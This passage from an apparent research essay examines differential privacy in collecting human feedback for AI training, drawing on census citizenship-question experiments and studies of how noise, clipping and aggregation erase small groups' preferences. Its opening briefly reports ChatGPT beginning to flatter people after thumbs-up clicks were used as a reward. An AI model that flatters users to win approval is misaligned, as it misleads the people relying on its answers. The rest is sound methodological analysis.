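Some people will object that feedback that shapes widely used models must be open to inspection. Their best argument is that totals can hide the problem an investigator is looking for. When OpenAI used clicks on the thumbs-up button as a reward and ChatGPT began to flatter people, a high count of approving clicks would have looked like success, but someone who read the conversations could have seen what people were approving of. Without access to the feedback, outsiders also can't check whether a collector discarded inconvenient labels, or whether most of the labels on a subject came from one firm.

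The opposing view is that an auditor can inspect totals and procedures without seeing individual choices. Elections work roughly like this. Officials check the register and observers watch the count, but nobody needs to know how a particular person voted. Opening the labels would bring back the exposure that made people answer dishonestly. It also wouldn't reveal much about sincerity, because a worker who picked the safe answer out of fear leaves the same record as one who liked it.

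The comparison with elections holds for only some feedback. An election asks everyone the same question, whereas a training set may contain only 40 labels about one medicine. At an epsilon of 1, an estimate from 40 labels has a standard error of about 17 points. If the manufacturer arranged for ten of them to be false, the estimate would move by up to 25 points, which an auditor could easily mistake for chance. Auditors can therefore rely on totals for questions that thousands of people answered, but not for rare ones.

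The collector can publish all the prompts and answers without exposing anyone's choice, provided that models or its own staff wrote them. Outsiders can then check whether the questions were slanted. They can also test the finished model to see whether it discourages unions or favours the medicine, although they won't learn from this who caused it.

Auditing users' own conversations and written comments requires reading them, because totals and public prompts are not a substitute. A small group of independent auditors, bound by confidentiality, could read a sample. The collector would have to tell contributors this before they write anything, and some would then write less.

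## Representativeness: whose feedback is lost

If contributors write less once they know that auditors may read their comments, the people with the most to hide will probably write least. The seventh premise, that the feedback still represents everyone, depends on participation (whether the people who give feedback resemble those the model will serve) and survival (whether a group's view is still there after the collector combines its labels with everyone else's). Privacy methods can help with participation but harm survival. For example, randomized response might persuade frightened people to take part, but add so much noise that the collector can't tell what they said.

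### Who stays away

The best experiments on refusal concern a citizenship question that was planned for the 2020 US census but dropped after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2019. The Census Bureau ran a trial with 480,000 homes, half of which were asked whether each member of the household was a citizen. The overall response rate was only 0.5 percentage points lower in those homes, a difference that could be due to chance.

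The effect on a few households was much larger than that average. *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response* (Brown and Heggeness, 2024) linked the addresses to tax, benefit and Social Security records, which also cover people who never replied. The response rate fell most in households where someone had an ITIN, a tax number for noncitizens who can't get a Social Security number. It was only 27.5% without the question and about 24% with it, a relative drop of 11%.

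| Households with at least one | Fall in response rate when the form asked about citizenship |
|---|---|
| ITIN holder | 11.1% |
| Noncitizen born in Latin America, with a Social Security number | 5.7% |
| US-born Hispanic person | 3.4% |
| US-born non-Hispanic Black person | 0.4% |

In regressions comparing the groups, only the ITIN households reacted significantly more strongly than households of US-born white people. Some people who replied left out others in their household. In online responses, the gap between the number of people a household reported having and the number it described grew by 36%.

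The last row of the table shows a limit of privacy protection. About 35% of households with a US-born Black member replied whether or not the question was asked, compared with 70% of all-white households. Since the question isn't what keeps these households from replying, protecting the answers to it wouldn't raise their response rate.

*Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census* (Baum, Dietrich and colleagues) reports a similar experiment with 9,035 members of online survey panels. It measured the share of later questions that people skipped, including ones unrelated to citizenship. Asking about citizenship raised this share by 3 points overall. Among Hispanic people born in Mexico or Central America, it rose from 9% to 19%. Among those born in Puerto Rico or Cuba, who are mostly US citizens, it rose by less than a point, which could be chance.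 People seem to have reacted to the danger they were in rather than to the subject itself. Hispanic respondents who saw the question also described a smaller share of their household as Hispanic, 53% instead of 59%.

Baum and colleagues estimated that the question would have removed about six million Hispanic people from the census. Their estimate is probably too high, since the effects were smaller in the Bureau's own trial than in other surveys. The spillover still matters to a collector of preference labels, because a worker who sees one alarming comparison about immigration could leave the next thirty comparisons unanswered, and the workers lost this way would mostly be immigrants.

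People may withhold feedback because they distrust the organisation asking, just as they may when a question is dangerous to answer. Lovato and Ghasemizade (2026) found in *Taste for Privacy* that traditionally marginalised groups were less comfortable sharing information with institutions of power, especially where they were more vulnerable. People who had adverse childhood experiences showed the same pattern.

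### Whether guarantees bring people in

Vignette studies by Nanayakkara and colleagues, among others, found that people say they would share more if they hear about strong protection. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022) came closer to real behaviour in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*. They asked 308 people in the US to upload a record of which of 200 websites they had visited, after software had changed between 1% and 49% of the entries. The upload was fake, but participants only learned that afterwards.

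Neither the amount of noise nor the explanation of it significantly affected whether participants agreed. Three quarters gave the same answer before and after they read about the protection. Of the rest, more changed from yes to no than from no to yes. Many also didn't understand that local DP protects their data from the researchers themselves, so that protection couldn't reassure them. In two surveys, only 29% and 39% understood that the researchers wouldn't know for certain which sites someone had visited.

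This is discouraging, but only 36% of participants were unwilling to share at the start. Smart and colleagues say they can't draw firm conclusions about people who really worry about privacy, the group that matters most here.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) looked at groups separately. It asked 795 job seekers in Europe how acceptable it would be to give details such as their ethnicity to help check hiring software for discrimination. With anonymisation and encryption, the average acceptance score was 76 out of 100. Splitting the data between two organisations raised it to 86. A five-dollar gift card made a much bigger difference, raising the score from 40 with no payment to 80.

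Non-white participants were more willing than white ones to share under the basic protection (80 against 74), contrary to what the census experiments might suggest. They were also more willing to let a commercial company store the data. Perhaps they expected to gain more from a check on discrimination. When the data was split between two organisations, the difference between the groups was no longer significant, so this stronger protection apparently did more to persuade the white participants.

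Everyone in these studies had already agreed to take a survey, so the studies exclude people who would decline, whom a collector most needs to hear from. No experiment seems to have offered a formal privacy guarantee to some people but not others, then recorded which groups took part. Until someone runs one, the claim that DP makes feedback more inclusive is plausible but untested.

### What noise leaves of a small group

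Suppose 100,000 people compare the two answers on whether someone on effective HIV treatment should tell a new partner, and 200 of them have HIV themselves. If opinion in a group is evenly split, the collector can estimate it to within these margins in 95% of cases:

| Contributors in the group | No noise | Randomized response, epsilon 1 | Noise added only to the total, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
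| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 6.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 15.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 13.9 points | 30.0 points | 14.9 points |

Randomized response roughly doubles every margin of error. This is harmless for the whole population, but a margin of 15 points for the 200 can hide a clear majority. If 60% of them prefer the answer about treatment and legal advice, the noisy estimate will fall below 50% about one time in ten, compared with one in five hundred for an estimate from true labels.

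Higher participation could make up for the precision lost to noise. At an epsilon of 1, noisy labels from 200 people are as precise as true labels from 43. If only 43 of the 200 would have taken part without the noise, the collector loses no precision by adding it, and also gets labels from people who would have been too afraid to take part. But if 150 would have taken part anyway, the noise removes more precision than the other 50 people add.

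The last column shows that privacy protection alone need not hide a small group's feedback. The noise added to a total is typically 1.4 people however small the group, which is tolerable even for a group of 50. It becomes a problem when the collector wants many totals. If everyone judges 50 comparisons and epsilon covers all of a person's labels together, the simplest method has to add noise of about 71 people to each total. That is 0.07 percentage points for the 100,000 people and 35 points for the 200.

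### Small populations in the 2020 census

The US census is a large-scale test of this problem. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Census Bureau added the same amount of noise to statistics at the same geographic level, so small counts had larger relative errors. Small counts are normal for most racial groups in the US. According to *Reconstruction of age distributions from differentially private census data*, 87% of counties had 1,000 or fewer American Indian or Alaska Native residents in 2020, and 55% had 1,000 or fewer Black residents, compared with 5% for white residents.

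Early test versions of the system distorted figures for small groups. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* reports that in McCulloch County, Texas, for example, the noisy population counts made the death rate of Black residents look about a third higher than the older method did. In Clarke County, Virginia, they made the rate for Hispanic residents look 18% lower. The rates for white residents in both counties barely changed. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) found that the system shifted people in the data from racially mixed areas to more uniform ones. This may be because the Bureau aimed for accuracy in the count of each area's largest racial group.

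Besides raising epsilon, the Bureau gave American Indian and Alaska Native areas their own branch in the geographic hierarchy to make their counts more accurate. Li and colleagues traced the effect across three versions. In Massachusetts, where Black residents make up 7% of the population and live mostly around Boston, the 2019 and 2020 versions tended to undercount them in small areas. The 2022 version did not undercount them on average, but its errors still varied more for Black residents than for white residents. In Georgia, where 31% of the population is Black, the errors were similar for both groups.

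Health officials would draw the same conclusions even from the early versions. After adjusting for poverty, the rate of death before 65 was 16% to 17% higher among Black residents of Massachusetts than among white residents, whichever version Li and colleagues used. The model pooled hundreds of small areas, so the noise in each one had little effect on the result.

Kenny and colleagues found that the final system was about as accurate as record swapping, and that both methods produced nearly unbiased counts of racial groups on average. But the errors were substantially larger for Hispanic and multiracial people, and an average over thousands of places can hide a bias in some of them. The Bureau used an epsilon of 17.14 for tables about people. A collector that wants an epsilon of 1 should expect larger errors for small groups.

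### Unequal accuracy in private training

Training a model with DP-SGD can disadvantage minorities even before any noise is added. Suppose 1,000 people compare a blunt and a reassuring answer, and 950 prefer the blunt one. Ordinary training stops when the model gives the blunt answer a 95% chance of winning. At that point, each of the 950 labels pushes the model toward the blunt answer with a strength of 0.05, and each of the other 50 pushes it toward the reassuring answer with a strength of 0.95, so the two totals are equal.

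DP-SGD clips any push longer than a fixed length, say 0.5, to that length. The majority's weak pushes are unaffected, but the minority's total falls from 47.5 to 25. The model therefore keeps moving towards the majority until it gives the reassuring answer a 2.6% chance instead of 5%, roughly halving the minority's apparent size. The noise that DP-SGD adds then obscures the minority's remaining signal sooner than the majority's.

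Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for under-represented groups. For example, a model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

Later work suggests that the harm isn't inevitable. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reported that private medical image classifiers showed no larger differences between demographic groups than non-private ones when they started from a large pre-trained model and used DP only for the final training. Feedback collectors also start from a pre-trained model, but a medical image usually has a right answer that holds for every group, and a model that has learned to find it for one group can often find it for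 another. When groups want different answers, better general knowledge doesn't reveal what the smaller group wants. Studies of private preference training mostly report overall accuracy and win rates, which could stay high even if a small group's view disappeared.

### Counting people who would rather not be counted

A collector can't tell whether it has lost the patients' view unless it knows which contributors are patients, and that is the detail they most want to hide. The citizenship trial shows how easily such a loss goes unnoticed. When researchers compared neighbourhoods, the question seemed to have little effect, even in areas with many immigrants. The drop among ITIN households appeared only when Brown and Heggeness linked individual addresses to government records. A company that collects feedback has no such records, and few people would want it to have them.

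Randomising the personal details doesn't work for rare groups. If each of the 100,000 contributors also answers "do you have HIV?" through randomized response at an epsilon of 1, about 146 of the 200 patients will have a "yes" on file, along with 26,840 people who don't have HIV. Only one "yes" in 185 comes from a patient, so researchers can't tell from the file what the patients think. They can't even tell whether the file includes any patients, because the estimate of their number has a margin of error of about 600.

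Adding noise to the totals works better. Each phone could split a contributor's group and choice between two servers, which would add up the four combinations and publish noisy totals. At an epsilon of 1, the noise would add about one percentage point of error to the estimated share among the 200. He et al. describe a similar design for hiring, in which a trusted third party and the company each hold one share of a candidate's ethnicity and jointly calculate how often each group gets the job. They prefer exact results to noisy ones because audits often cover few people. They cite tests in which noisy fairness statistics were reliable with 1,000 people at an epsilon of 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 at 0.05. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process details such as ethnicity to detect bias if they use strong safeguards.

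Even with perfect cryptography, someone has to ask people for their demographic details. Baum and colleagues' results suggest asking last, so that the question can't affect the labels. Asking for more information may also help. The job seekers were more willing to share their demographic details together with their qualifications and the hiring decision than on their own, possibly because the larger request seemed more useful.

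### Giving small groups more weight

Once the collector knows which groups are small, it can recruit more of their members. Most of the first participants in He et al. were white, so the researchers gathered another 300 responses from non-white people. Under randomized response, a collector would need 936 HIV patients instead of 200 to bring the margin of error for that group back to 7 points. For rarer conditions, that many willing patients may not exist.

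The collector could also give small groups a larger epsilon. To reduce the patients' margin from 15 points to 10, their labels would need an epsilon of about 1.7. Seeing a patient's label could then shift someone's odds on the patient's true choice by a factor of 5.5, compared with 2.7 for everyone else. The patients have the most to fear but would get the weakest protection, which the collector could hardly justify unless the patients had chosen it themselves.

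Another way is to train a separate model for each kind of taste, so that the majority doesn't outvote the minority. Gao and Yang do this when they create artificial comparisons. On one dataset, three groups gave better results than one, and adding more made little difference. But the method can still lose a rare view. The noise has to be large enough for the smallest group, so they discard groups with too few comparisons. A remaining group with 0.2% of the comparisons would decide only about two prompts in a thousand. When they train with PPO instead of DPO, they average the groups' reward models into a single score, which again mixes the minority's preferences with the majority's.

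### Erasing groups without noise

A collector that doesn't add noise to its data has to hide small groups in some other way. In *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, John Quinterno, who coordinates North Carolina's State Data Center, discusses how the 2026 ban on noise affects the census. He gives the example of a block with one Asian American household. Publishing the true figures exposes the household, and withholding them leaves the town without data. With noise, the Census Bureau could publish figures for the block and keep the town's totals about right.

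Without noise, the Census Bureau can protect people in a census block by merging it with others, which affects rural areas and tribal communities most. If it withholds the block's figures instead, it often has to withhold others too, so that nobody can work out the missing ones by subtraction. In North Carolina, 59% of incorporated towns have at most 2,500 residents. The last noise-free data for drawing voting districts date from 1980, and Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) notes that they contained much less detail on race and ethnicity.

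Similarly, a collector could report only groups of at least 500, or merge HIV patients with everyone who has a chronic illness. Either rule removes the 200 patients' view altogether. Fifteen points of random error is better, because the errors tend to cancel when the collector averages many comparisons with new contributors.

Combining everyone's feedback into one score per answer is the most common way to lose a minority's preferences, and it does so even without privacy protection. Suppose 55% of the people without HIV prefer the answer that opens with a warning, and all 200 patients with HIV prefer the other one. With exact labels from everybody, support for the warning is 54.9%, so the model learns to give the warning to everyone, including the patients.

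Survey data can lose minority views even before noise is added. Qi and colleagues first reduce each group's answers to the median. If 60% of a country choose 2 on a four-point scale and 40% choose 4, the label is 2, and the training data omits the 40%. In their second test, which used sampled answers instead, models trained with little or no noise were too confident in the most popular answer, giving it an average probability of 75%, compared with 58% among the people surveyed. With strong privacy, the models' average fell below 51%, which Qi and colleagues see as preserving diversity. But the uncorrected noise also gives more weight to answers that hardly anyone chose.

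A collector would have to count each patient's label about fifty times for the patients' view to prevail on a question about their own treatment. That may be fair, since patients know most about the subject and have to live with the advice. But the collector can't verify who has HIV without causing the exposure it set out to prevent. With that weighting and an epsilon of 1, someone who falsely claimed to have HIV and bypassed the randomiser would count as about 79 people.
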